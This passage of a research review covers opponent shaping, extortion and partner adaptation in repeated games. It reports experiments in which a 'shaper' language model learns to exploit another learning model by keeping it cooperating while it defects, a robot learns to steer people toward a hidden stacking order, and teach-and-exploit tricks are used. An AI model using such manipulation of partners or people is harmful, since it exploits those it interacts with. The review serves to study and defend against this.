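The naive learner would have done better by defecting in every round, which guarantees at least −2, so extortion alone can't explain its score. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates. It then alternates between a policy resembling extortion, which keeps the learner cooperating, and plain defection, which exploits that cooperation. The learner makes only one small update to its policy after each game, so it is always responding to a policy that M-FOS may already have dropped.

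Faster adaptation prevents this trick but leaves the agent open to ordinary extortion. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a player that could see M-FOS's next policy and calculate a best response before playing. M-FOS learned a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion policy and averaged −0.71.

Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary with a broader search could exploit a LOLA agent. The LOLA result shows that it can, though not reliably. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two search methods, a genetic algorithm and PPO, and reported the better result for each pairing. The genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates policies and keeps the best, found the exploit. PPO did not find it, and under PPO M-FOS and LOLA scored −1.03 and −1.02, close to mutual cooperation.

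M-FOS could see the other player's policy parameters in these games, which a real partner rarely could. In Coins it had to rely on past moves, but it still averaged 44.26 points against a PPO learner, which averaged −24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other earned 4.25 each.

M-FOS can also lose. In chicken, the advantage went to the player that committed first. LOLA starts driving straight after its first update and keeps doing so, and M-FOS learned to swerve, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could choose its first policy instead of starting from a random one, it scored 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5.

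### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the approach to language models. Both players started as copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-source model, and chose each move by producing a single letter. One player, the ordinary learner, saw a description of the game and the previous round in its prompt, and its weights changed after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, also saw how often each outcome had occurred over a series of five games. Its weights changed only after the series, so its reward depended on what the learner did after several updates.

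Average points per round, measured after training, were:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner paired with the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects against a cooperator earns 4 points, so the shaper came close to the highest possible score. It cooperated often at the start of training, then cut back sharply, held steady at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced its cooperation further. The learner kept cooperating with a partner that almost always defected, although it could have earned 1 point per round by defecting. A learner that hardly ever defects has few chances to discover this. The scores come from 100 games played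 after training, so they do not show whether the learner would have started defecting with more training.

The shaper's extra information does not explain its success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner the running counts for the current game, both players still ended up defecting. The shaper's advantage also held when they changed the prompt, although presenting the payoffs as a table reduced the shaper's score to 3.50 and raised the learner's to 0.53.

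These experiments used one small model in games with two moves, and the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game. The shaper's partner had weights that kept changing in response to the games it played, so it was a different target from a model with fixed weights that adapts only to what it reads.

### Influencing partners that change how they adapt

An agent that varies how it adapts may still be open to influence. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) tested a program, RILI, designed to influence such partners. In one task, RILI controls a car that tries to overtake another, which suddenly changes lanes. The other driver may move into the lane where it was last overtaken, choose a lane based on the first car's early movements, or cycle through the lanes regardless of what the first car does. RILI uses the last four encounters to predict the other driver's next choice,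 and learns which of its own moves lead to choices that help it overtake.

In training, the other driver had a 1% chance of switching rules without notice after each encounter. RILI did better on average than two earlier methods that assume a single rule, in this task and two others. The final tests measured its performance with each rule separately, so they show that RILI had learned to handle all three but not how fast it would notice a change. Varying the rule gives an agent little protection if it keeps returning to rules its partner has practised with.

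Parekh and colleagues then tried RILI on 18 people. A robot arm pushed four blocks different distances across a table, and the participant stacked them into a tower. The robot got a higher reward the closer the tower came to a particular order, which it never revealed. Within 35 towers, it had learned to space the blocks so that people stacked them in roughly that order. Over the last five towers, it earned significantly more reward than a robot using one of the earlier methods.

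The participants had no stake in which tower they built, so they had no reason to resist. The experimenters had also told them how to respond to the blocks, such as by building from the top down, and only three people tried each combination of method and instruction. The study is better evidence that a robot can learn a person's habits than that it can change the behavior of someone with other goals.

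### Teaching a false lesson

A partner can also mislead an agent that models its behaviour. The partner pretends to have a weakness, waits for the agent to respond, and then punishes the response. Opponent-modelling researchers call this "teach and exploit".

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that moves at random breaks even on average, whatever the other player does. Suppose it does this for 20 rounds, sees rock every time, and from then on plays the best response to the other player's record. It starts playing paper, and the other player switches to scissors. The agent loses ten rounds before paper stops being the best response to the record. Because the agent moved at random for the first 20 rounds, the other player could mislead it without losing anything on average. If the agent had started responding in the second round, it would have won 19 rounds before the switch.

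A partner in the prisoner's dilemma can exploit an agent's tolerance in a similar way. For the CUSUM agent described earlier, three cooperative moves cancel one defection, so a partner that knows the test can defect every fourth round indefinitely without setting off the alarm. It then earns 3.5 points per round and the agent earns 2.25. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would let the partner defect several times in a row before it had to cooperate again.

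Practising with difficult opponents only partly prepares an agent for one that sets a trap and then switches policy. *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to exploit unfamiliar players after a few games. Some of the practice opponents learn to minimise what the agent earns after adapting. But each opponent keeps the same policy while the agent adapts and while its adapted policy is scored, so the agent never practises against one that switches between the two stages.

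### What protection costs

One defence is to limit how much the agent can lose by trusting its model of the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it could respond to the model until it was five points behind, then play at random. Its expected loss would never exceed five points. However, an unlucky start can make it stop exploiting a player who does have a weakness.

The same limit works less well in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent can guarantee itself 1 point per round by always defecting, so it might cooperate as long as its total never falls more than five points below this guaranteed total. After fifty rounds of mutual cooperation, it is 100 points ahead. A partner could then defect 105 times before the agent stopped cooperating. If earlier gains did not count towards the limit, the agent would stop after five defections. But in a long game, a few accidents would be enough to end cooperation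 with an honest partner.

A second approach is to limit how far the agent's model can move away from a range of plausible opponents. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, tested this with simulated bodies, a swimmer and an ant, whose joints were divided between two players. One player tried to move the body forward and the other tried to move it back. Their agent trains against a model of its opponent, and three goals shape that model:

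- imitating the opponent's moves in ten recorded episodes;
- staying close to a set of five opponent policies trained in advance;
- finding weaknesses in the agent's own play.

In Shen and How's experiment, the agent adapted to one opponent while a second opponent learned to exploit it. They scored its adaptation to the first opponent and its robustness to the second relative to two reference agents. An agent trained directly against the first opponent scored 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness, and one trained only on the prepared policies scored 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness.

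| Model of the opponent | Swimmer: adaptation, robustness | Ant: adaptation, robustness |
|---|---|---|
| All three goals | 0.50, 1.01 | 0.60, 0.79 |
| Not kept close to prepared policies | 0.67, −0.92 | 0.76, −0.60 |
| No search for weaknesses | 0.52, 1.07 | 0.48, 0.25 |

Staying close to the prepared policies made the agent much harder to exploit, but lost about half of the possible benefit of adapting. Searching for weaknesses gave a clear benefit only with the ant. These figures may somewhat overstate the method's performance, since Shen and How chose the balance between the goals using results against the same two opponents. They note that earlier safe methods worked only in games where the program is given every possible course of play.

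The players in these tests had directly opposed interests, so the agent lost little by being cautious. In the prisoner's dilemma, guarding against the worst possible partner means always defecting. Keeping an agent close to that policy would make it safe but prevent the cooperation it was supposed to achieve.

### Refusing unequal terms

An agent can also resist extortion with an "unbending" policy, against which an extortioner scores lower the larger the share it demands. Chen and Fu (2023) looked for such policies in *Outlearning extortioners*. An agent using one of them always cooperates after mutual cooperation. It cooperates 30% of the time after its partner alone defected, 80% after it alone defected, and 20% after mutual defection. Over a long game, its average score falls short of 3 points per round by twice as much as its partner's.

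The scores below are points per round, with the extortioner's first:

| Extortion factor | Agent always cooperates | Unbending agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal terms) | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 |

An extortioner that adjusts its demands to maximize its own score will lower them until both players earn 3 points per round. If it keeps its extortion factor at 3, the unbending agent earns about half a point less per round than it would by giving in. The agent's policy also benefits a constant defector, which earns 1.89 points per round while the agent earns 0.78, less than it would get by defecting.

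Chen and Fu reverse Press and Dyson's assumption about which player holds its policy fixed and which adapts. They also study the case where both adapt, and report that the unbending player can still bring about fair cooperation, even when it learns quickly, if it keeps some resistance. With certain unbending policies, though, an adapting partner that starts out uncooperative can end up always defecting.

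People often refuse extortion too. According to Chen and Fu, participants in earlier experiments cooperated much less with computer extortioners, which reduced the extortioners' earnings. But some people give in when they know the other player is a preprogrammed computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that an extortionate program earned more than a generous one when the game was long and participants knew they were playing a computer. In the end, more than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. This fits Press and Dyson's reasoning, since refusal is pointless if the other player cannot respond to it.

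### When being open to influence helps

An agent that nobody could influence would be safe from all these tactics, but its partner would have no reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat gives its partner a reason by responding to the partner's moves, and it can't be retrained because its policy is fixed. However, an agent with a fixed policy can't abandon a poor convention.

In the stag hunt, an agent can benefit from having a policy that can change. Two players who both hunt stag earn 4 points each, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing, so hunting hare is safer. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment, two ordinary learners settled on hare in nine out of ten runs, earning 1 point each. When a learner was paired with a shaper instead, every run ended with both hunting stag, and the learner gained as much as the shaper.

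In another test, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 points to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then preferred mutual cooperation, and the learner scored 2.86 points per round, compared with 0.10 in the earlier test. The learner was equally open to influence in both tests, and its score depended on the shaper's payoffs.

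Two agents can also influence each other. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, two extortioners pressured each other into cooperating in some training runs. Similarly, according to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS exploits naive learners when it trains with them, but two copies that train to shape each other learn to reciprocate. Lu and colleagues got this reciprocity by starting with naive learners and gradually replacing them with M-FOS agents, because the outcome of training from scratch depends heavily on the starting policies. Meulemans and colleagues found that M-FOS agents ended in mutual defection under different training conditions.

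Extortion can give way to cooperation only if the players keep adapting. If two extortioners both hold to a factor of 3, each demands three times the other's gain over the 1 point per round they would get from mutual defection. They can satisfy both demands only if neither gains anything, so both end up defecting.

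## Training on a sequence of partners and forgetting old conventions

Even in a common-payoff game, where nobody gains from exploiting a partner, an agent that trains at length with a new partner can lose the ability to work with the old one. In the partner swaps within an episode described earlier, by contrast, the agent had to respond before its weights could change.

### How a new convention overwrites an old one

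Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, use a game in which two players each pick one of four arms without consulting each other. They earn a point if they pick the same arm and it is a good one. If only arm 1 is good, any sensible player picks it. If arms 2 and 4 are both good, the players have to settle on the same one. Their choice is a convention, and another pair might settle on the other arm.

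This example keeps only the two good arms, left and right. Partner A always picks left and partner B always picks right. The agent has one adjustable weight, *θ*, and picks left with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*θ*)). With A, its average score is *p*, and each gradient update raises *θ* by *δp*(1 − *p*), where *δ* is the step size. With B, its average score is 1 − *p*, and each update lowers *θ* by the same amount.

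Suppose the agent trains with A until it picks left 99% of the time, and then trains with B. Each update with B undoes part of what it learned with A, and by the time it picks right 99% of the time, its score with A has fallen from 0.99 to 0.01. The first updates with B are about a twenty-fifth as large as they would be if it picked left 50% of the time, because it rarely picks right and so rarely gets the reward for it. If the steps are small, it needs as many updates to get back to 50% as it took to climb from 50% to 99%.

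No value of *θ* suits both partners, since the two scores always add up to 1. To keep both conventions, the agent needs a way to tell the partners apart. In a game of many rounds, it could pick left first and then copy the partner's previous choice, which would lose at most one round with either partner. But training with A alone doesn't favor copying, because always picking left scores just as well.

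Most weights in a neural network serve several purposes. The weights that help a cook in Overcooked find the onions may also help it keep out of a particular partner's way. Training with a new partner can therefore damage general skills along with the old convention.

### Measuring what an agent keeps

Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, define measures for an agent that trains with *T* partners in turn. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be its score with partner *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1, after it has trained with partner *i*. After *t* partners,

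average score = (1/*t*) Σ *a*ₜⱼ, summed over partners 1 to *t*

forgetting = (1/(*t* − 1)) Σ [(best earlier score with partner *j*) − *a*ₜⱼ], summed over partners 1 to *t* − 1

average future score = (1/(*T* − *t*)) Σ *a*ₜⱼ, summed over partners *t* + 1 to *T*.

The average future score measures transfer to partners later in the sequence. For partners who never appear in it, Nekoei and colleagues compare the agent's scores before and after the whole sequence:

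generalisation improvement = (1/*K*) Σ (*a*_after − *a*_before), summed over *K* unfamiliar partners.

In the two-option game, the agent that trained with A and then B has an average score of 0.50 and forgetting of 0.98. An agent that always tossed a coin would also average 0.50, but with no forgetting, so low forgetting means little unless the agent learned something first.

*MEAL* measures forgetting differently. It calculates the fraction by which the agent's score with a partner has dropped at each later test, compared with the end of their training together, and counts any improvement as zero. It then averages these fractions, giving more weight to earlier tests. An agent that loses a convention immediately therefore gets a worse result than one that loses it slowly, even if both have lost it by the end.

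### Lifelong Hanabi: five partners in turn

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They exchange a limited number of hints and score up to 25 points by building ordered stacks of cards. Players can give a hint a private meaning. Shih and colleagues mention trained agents that used a hint about red or yellow to signal that the other player's newest card was playable. A partner without this convention would misread the hint.

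Nekoei and colleagues built a pool of more than 100 agents, each trained by playing with itself. Agents trained by one method, SAD, averaged 23.85 points in self-play but 7.70 with other agents trained by the same method. The researchers then trained one agent from the pool, the learner, with five others in turn, each with a fixed policy. They chose partners that scored poorly with one another, and in the harder version the learner also scored poorly with them at the start.

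They compared several ways of training the learner:

- Plain training continues with each new partner and takes no precautions.
- Experience replay stores games with earlier partners and mixes them into every update.
- A-GEM checks each update against the stored games and removes the part that would make the agent worse at them.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered with earlier partners. An "online" version keeps one running record of which weights mattered.

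They also trained a learner with all five partners at once, to show what the network could achieve without having to remember anything. Each method used either Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, or plain gradient steps (SGD). These are the results of the harder test, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Adam: average score | Adam: forgetting | Adam: average after a few more updates | SGD: average score | SGD: forgetting |
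|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Experience replay | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| A-GEM | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| EWC | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Online EWC | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| All partners at once | 0.70 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0 |

If plain training with Adam worked as well with the last partner as with the others, these figures imply that the learner's score with an earlier partner fell from about 22 points to 7. The same calculation for SGD gives a fall from about 16 points to 12. The SGD learner forgot less, but it had also learned less in the first place. SGD reached only 0.50 even with all partners available at once, so forgetting can't have been its main problem.

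The choice of optimiser mattered as much as the methods designed to prevent forgetting. Plain training with SGD had a higher average than every sequential method with Adam except online EWC.

Some of the lost skill was easy to recover. The middle column of the table shows the learner's scores with each partner after a few updates with that partner. With these updates, the score for plain training rose from 0.39 to 0.52. Fifty updates helped considerably more than ten, and further updates added little.

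Training in sequence also improved scores with unfamiliar partners. A learner using experience replay improved from 8.23 to 16.32 points when paired with 20 agents from across the pool, while its score with a copy of itself fell from 23.89 to 20.91. A learner that already did well with unfamiliar partners improved much less, from 17.84 to 19.17, but 19.17 was the highest score with such partners of any agent in the comparison. The average future score tended to rise when the learner met a new partner and fall as training continued. Nekoei and colleagues suggest that the learner first picked up skills that were useful with other partners and then adapted too closely to the current one.

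These are early results from a short sequence of partners, none of which learned. The researchers wrote that, in preliminary experiments, partners that did learn were extremely difficult for the methods of the time. They also did not settle how much the order of the partners matters.

### Elastic weight consolidation

When an agent trains with partner *k*, EWC adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

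loss = (loss with partner *k*) + (*λ*/2) Σₜ Σᵢ *I*ₜᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *c*ₜᵢ)²

The sums cover every earlier partner *t* and every weight *i*. *c*ₜᵢ is the value that weight *i* had when training with partner *t* ended, and *I*ₜᵢ is its importance for that partner. EWC estimates importance using the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weight alters the agent's action probabilities. *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

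Suppose the agent can learn a new partner's convention by increasing two weights by any amounts that add up to 1. One weight has an importance of 9 with the old partner, and the other has an importance of 1. The penalty is smallest when the more important weight increases by 0.1 and the other by 0.9, so the agent learns the new convention with little damage to the old one. In the two-option game, though, the only weight has to move one way for A and the other way for B, so EWC can only make the agent slower to give up left.

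The penalties also accumulate. After a hundred partners, a hundred terms hold each weight near its past values. Online EWC replaces them with a single term, centred on the most recent values, and updates the importance of each weight by

new importance = *γ* × (old importance) + (importance with the latest partner),

where *γ* is between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.9, what the agent recorded with one partner counts for about 35% as much after ten more partners.

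*MEAL* tested EWC and online EWC on long sequences of Overcooked kitchens, using a scale on which 1 is the best a single cook could do. After 10 kitchens, EWC averaged 1.60 and online EWC 1.55. After 100 kitchens, EWC had fallen to 0.23, while online EWC was still at 1.45. A test with only five or ten partners could therefore miss EWC's main weakness.

### Eight cooks in a row

In the partner experiment in *MEAL*, the kitchen stays the same while the partner changes. The agent trains for 100 million steps with each of eight fixed partners, always in the same order. The first three come from a population trained to cooperate well with their own copies and badly with each other. The fourth is a planner that cooks roughly as a person would. It is followed by a partner that only handles onions, one that only handles plates, one that moves at random and one that stands still. The researchers ran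 the sequence in four well-known Overcooked kitchens.

With plain fine-tuning, the agent forgot sharply at every change of partner. In Coordination Ring, one of the harder kitchens, its score with each partner collapsed almost as soon as training moved to the next. Agents trained with online EWC and online MAS (which measures a weight's importance by its effect on the network's output) forgot far less. Their scores with the earliest partners stayed near or above 1 long after training had moved on. They retained less of what they learned with the last few partners. Because the partners always came in the same order, this could be due either to those partners' habits or to their late position.

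The results appear mainly as charts. Some of the eight partners test conventions better than others. An agent paired with a partner that stands still has to cook alone, so remembering that partner mostly means remembering how to cook. The three incompatible partners at the start are a better test of conventions, and agents trained with the two protective methods remembered those partners well.

The researchers also tried giving the network a separate output layer, or "head", for each partner on top of a shared trunk, as in deep BPR+. The trunk turns the image of the kitchen into signals, which the head turns into actions. Separate heads improved both scores and retention for online EWC and online MAS, but did not help plain fine-tuning, which sometimes did better with a single head.

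A stored head works only if the signals it receives from the trunk keep their meaning. For example, a positive signal might mean that the pot is full, and the head for partner A might respond by making the agent fetch a plate. If training with partner B changes the trunk so that the same signal means that the pot is empty, A's unchanged head will make the agent fetch plates at the wrong time. EWC and MAS limit changes to the trunk, so the old heads remain usable.

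*MEAL* contrasts this result with its experiments on changing kitchens, where removing the separate heads cut performance to about a third. But that test covered only methods that guard against forgetting (EWC, MAS and a replay method), not plain fine-tuning, so the two results may be consistent.

A pair can also lose a convention without its score falling. In some of the kitchen experiments, both cooks learned, and the researchers measured how differently the two behaved. With EWC in the easiest kitchens, the forgetting measure was 0.01 for soup deliveries but 0.58 for this difference in behavior. The pair still delivered soup but no longer divided the work as before. That does no harm while both cooks change together, but a partner who still expected the old division of work would notice. The measure of behavioral difference is crude because it would not change if the cooks swapped roles.

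### Keeping the rules apart from the conventions

EWC has to estimate which weights matter. Shih and colleagues instead built a network with separate parts for the rules of the task and the habits of each partner. A shared task module gives each action *a* in situation *s* a probability *g*(*a*|*s*), and also passes on a summary *z* of the situation. Each partner *i* has its own module, which gives probabilities *h*ᵢ(*a*|*z*). The agent multiplies the two:

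*π*ᵢ(*a*|*s*) = *g*(*a*|*s*) × *h*ᵢ(*a*|*z*) / *Z*ᵢ,

where *Z*ᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The product alone does not determine which module learns what. The task module could absorb one partner's habits, and the other partner modules could then learn to cancel them. Shih and colleagues prevent this with a penalty,

*D*(*s*) = Σₐ |*g*(*a*|*s*) − (1/*n*) Σᵢ *π*ᵢ(*a*|*s*)|,

which pushes the task module towards the average of the agent's policies with all *n* training partners. Suppose arms 2 and 4 are good, and half the partners use each. The task module then learns to give each of those arms a probability of one half, and the partner modules learn which one to use with whom. When a new partner arrives, the agent adds a blank partner module and keeps the task module. It never wastes a turn on arms 1 and 3, so it has a 50% chance of matching the partner on its first try instead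 of 25%. Where only one arm is good, it picks that arm immediately.

In the arm game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi, agents with this penalty generally adapted to a new partner better than the comparison agents, including one with the same kind of modules but no penalty. This suggests that the separation itself helped.

The design assumes that partners keep their conventions when the task changes. Shih and colleagues tested this assumption on 23 pairs of people. Each pair played three versions of the arm game five times and then three new versions. One new version had the same two good arms as a version they had already played, and another had a different two. On their first try, pairs coordinated much better when the good arms were familiar.

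The experiments show faster adaptation, but they do not test forgetting. The agent trained with its original partners in rotation, not one after another. When it adapts to a new partner, the task module also keeps learning, so the agent could still get worse at playing with old partners. Shih and colleagues also told the agent which partner it had, as in *MEAL*. An agent with a policy library, another form of memory, usually has to infer this from play.

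### Resetting the partner halfway through training

If an agent relies too much on one partner's conventions, replacing that partner during training might force it to learn more general skills. Luo and Li measure these skills by the agent's average improvement with ten partners it has not trained with. The team's own score can be misleading because the partner also learns. In one navigation task, an agent and its partner improved by 1.07 points together, but the partner had learned to make up for the agent. The trained agent scored 0.12 points lower with the partner's original, untrained version than the pair had scored before training.

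Luo and Li reset the partner halfway through some runs without resetting the agent. The effect on portable skill was −0.005 in a signalling game and +0.015 in navigation. Both estimates come from 12 matched sets of runs and are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Luo and Li conclude that simple resets cannot overcome an agent's dependence on its partner, but their experiment does not establish this. They reset the partner in both conditions, which differed only in whether the new partner then learned from its games with the agent or in a separate copy of the world. The near-zero result therefore means that the source of the partner's experience made little difference after a reset. Measuring the effect of the reset itself would have required a group of partners that were never reset.

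In a related test, when the agent stopped learning from stored games with the old partner, its portable skill improved slightly in the signalling game, by 0.024, but not in navigation. Experience replay in Lifelong Hanabi uses this kind of stored game to preserve old conventions. Stored games can therefore help an agent remember a former partner but also slow its adjustment to a new one.

The same preprint shows that a rigid convention can be very harmful. In Overcooked, pairs trained with MAPPO, a standard method for teams, scored 18.49 together. With ten unfamiliar partners, the trained agents averaged 2.99, down from 12.80 before any training. Some of these partners could cook well by themselves, but the trained agents got in their way, with collisions or blocked moves in 28% of time steps. Agents trained with another learning rule, Disco103, scored 9.96 with the same partners. Luo and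 Li credit that rule with greater flexibility, but its agents had scored only 2.81 with their own partners. These agents may have disrupted strangers less because they had learned fewer conventions.

### Remembering old partners and learning new ones

In the *MEAL* partner experiment, retaining old conventions did not visibly impair learning with new partners. In Coordination Ring, all three methods reached similar peak scores with every new partner. However, 100 million steps may be long enough for a slow learner to catch up, so the similar peaks do not show that the methods learned equally fast.

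*MEAL* measures learning speed directly in its experiments with changing kitchens. Let *C* be the agent's average score while it trains on a new kitchen and *S* the average of an agent that starts from scratch there. The measure, called forward transfer, is (*C* − *S*)/(1 − *S*). A negative value normally means that earlier training slowed the agent down. The formula gives the wrong sign if *S* exceeds 1, which is possible on this scale, so the figures are only a rough guide. These are the results for the easiest kitchens:

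| Method | Average score at the end | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.32 |
| A-GEM | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| EWC | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

EWC forgot almost nothing but was the slowest to learn, while A-GEM learned fastest but forgot a lot. Forgetting alone does not make an agent learn quickly, since plain fine-tuning forgot the most and still learned more slowly than online EWC. PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each kitchen and then freezes it, did well at both remembering and learning quickly. However, it will eventually run out of free weights, and *MEAL* does not report testing it with changing partners.

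How much an agent should remember depends on how often old partners come back. Suppose an agent that forgets needs 50 games to learn any partner's convention, including one it used to know. Another agent remembers every convention, but because its weights are protected, it needs 60 games to learn a new one. If a fraction *q* of partners are returning, the second agent needs an average of 60(1 − *q*) games per partner, which is less than 50 when *q* is above one sixth. If the forgetful agent could relearn an old convention in 10 games, as the quick recovery in Lifelong Hanabi suggests might be possible, the second agent would need fewer games on average only when *q* was above one half.

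## Language-model agents in repeated games with changing partners

A large language model can play a repeated game without any training for it. In the usual experiment, a program gives the model a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far, and asks for its next move. The program then adds both players' moves to the record and asks again. The model's weights never change, unlike those of the learners in Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaping experiments, so the model can adjust to its partner only by using the text in the prompt. The experiment therefore tests in-context adaptation. Weis and colleagues tested the same ability in small networks, but those networks had been trained on hundreds of thousands of prisoner's dilemma games.

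When language models are tested in repeated games, their partners are usually scripted and keep the same policy throughout. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for example, pairs four models with tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, for ten rounds each. Such games can show whether a model treats different partners differently, but not whether it would abandon a settled response when its partner's policy changes.

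### How the prompt can sway the result

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave gpt-5.2 the same description of a strategic, payoff-maximising player as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, changing the format alone shifted the model's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while another model's rate shifted by 1 point. A cooperation rate measured under a single prompt is weak evidence of how a model treats its partners. A switch experiment can partly avoid this problem by comparing games with and without the switch under the same prompt.

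Some prompts also contain hints. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) includes an instruction to think about patterns in the opponent's behavior and lists tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection as possible strategies. A model might notice a change in the opponent's strategy sooner with this prompt than with one that gives only the rules.

Experimenters also differ in how much of the history they show the model. Some include every earlier round, while *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) includes only the latest ten. Suppose a partner cooperates for 25 rounds and then defects for five. The full record shows cooperation in 83% of rounds and the ten-round record in 50%, so a model that goes by overall frequency would react sooner with the shorter record. But after five more rounds, the shorter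 record would no longer include the earlier cooperation, which might have been a reason to try cooperating again.

A known game length can also cause defection near the end, whatever the partner does. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* gives the number of rounds remaining, and *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes models that calculate this number in their written reasoning. If the partner switches policy shortly before the end and the model then defects, an experimenter can't tell whether the switch or the approaching end caused the defection.

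### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection. Changing the order of the options, their names or the unit of the payoffs made no difference.

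GPT-4 may have noticed that the partner had returned to cooperation and still kept defecting, because defecting is the best response to a partner that always cooperates. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3. So GPT-4 could forgive a defection when it had a reason to treat the defection as an accident. A partner that defected once and then played tit-for-tat would have been a better test, since forgiving that partner would have earned GPT-4 more points.

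GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its successors may behave differently. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines this question for other models.

### A direct test of a switch

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, replaced the partner's strategy with another in the middle of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave the same test to ten people, and compared them with the language model that had done best in a tournament against 240 classic strategies. Their table gives these averages:

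| Player and partner | Rounds to recover | Cooperation rate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, partner switches once | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |
| People, partner switches once | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |
| Model, fixed partner | 2.1 | 81.4% | 4.25 |
| People, fixed partner | 3.2 | 78.5% | 4.12 |

The model recovered 1.7 rounds sooner than the people did, but with only ten participants, a few slow players could account for much of that gap. The paper is also inconsistent about who adapted faster. Models rival or surpass people according to the abstract, adapt more slowly according to the introduction, and adapt faster according to the results section. Singh and colleagues also write that people cooperated more in the long run after the switch, but in their table people cooperated less than the model.

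The payoffs don't fit the cooperation rates either. The game used the usual payoffs, so a player can earn at most 3 points in a round when it cooperates and 5 when it defects. A player that cooperates in 66.8% of rounds can therefore average at most 3.66 points, but the table gives 4.01. Both figures could be right if they cover different rounds, such as the whole game for the payoff and only the rounds after the switch for cooperation. However, the same problem arises with fixed partners, where there was no switch. A player that cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can average at most 3.37 points, but the table gives 4.25.

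The meaning of "recover" is also unclear. The table includes recovery times for partners that never switched. If these are a baseline, the switch added only 1.6 rounds for the model and 2.2 for people, a much smaller difference. Elsewhere, Singh and colleagues describe recovery as a return to the earlier level of cooperation, but when a cooperative partner starts defecting, returning to that level is the opposite of adapting. After this kind of switch, the models' cooperation immediately fell by about 20% and then slowly rose again. The researchers interpret this as the models learning that defection had become the better choice, but such learning would have made cooperation keep falling.

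At most, the experiment shows that language models changed their play within a few rounds of a switch. It is weak evidence that they adapt well or faster than people.

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment that tests a current frontier model with a partner that switches policy during a game in which the players can cooperate, but the search was too brief to rule one out. Most of the newer work compares how a model behaves with different partners, each of which keeps one policy throughout.

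### Generous partners, extortioners and strangers

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, paired five small open models with generous and extortionate partners. The extortioners used policies of the kind Press and Dyson described, while the generous partners favoured lasting mutual cooperation. Each partner kept its policy for a 30-round game. The researchers calculated two measures of how a model responds:

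difference between partners = (cooperation rate with generous partners) − (cooperation rate with extortioners)

drop after betrayal = (cooperation rate after mutual cooperation) − (cooperation rate after only the partner defected).

Tit-for-tat has a drop of 1, because it always cooperates in the first case and never in the second. A player that always cooperates scores 0 on both measures. The models scored as follows:

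| Models | Difference between partners | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Two instruction-tuned models | −0.03 | −0.07 |

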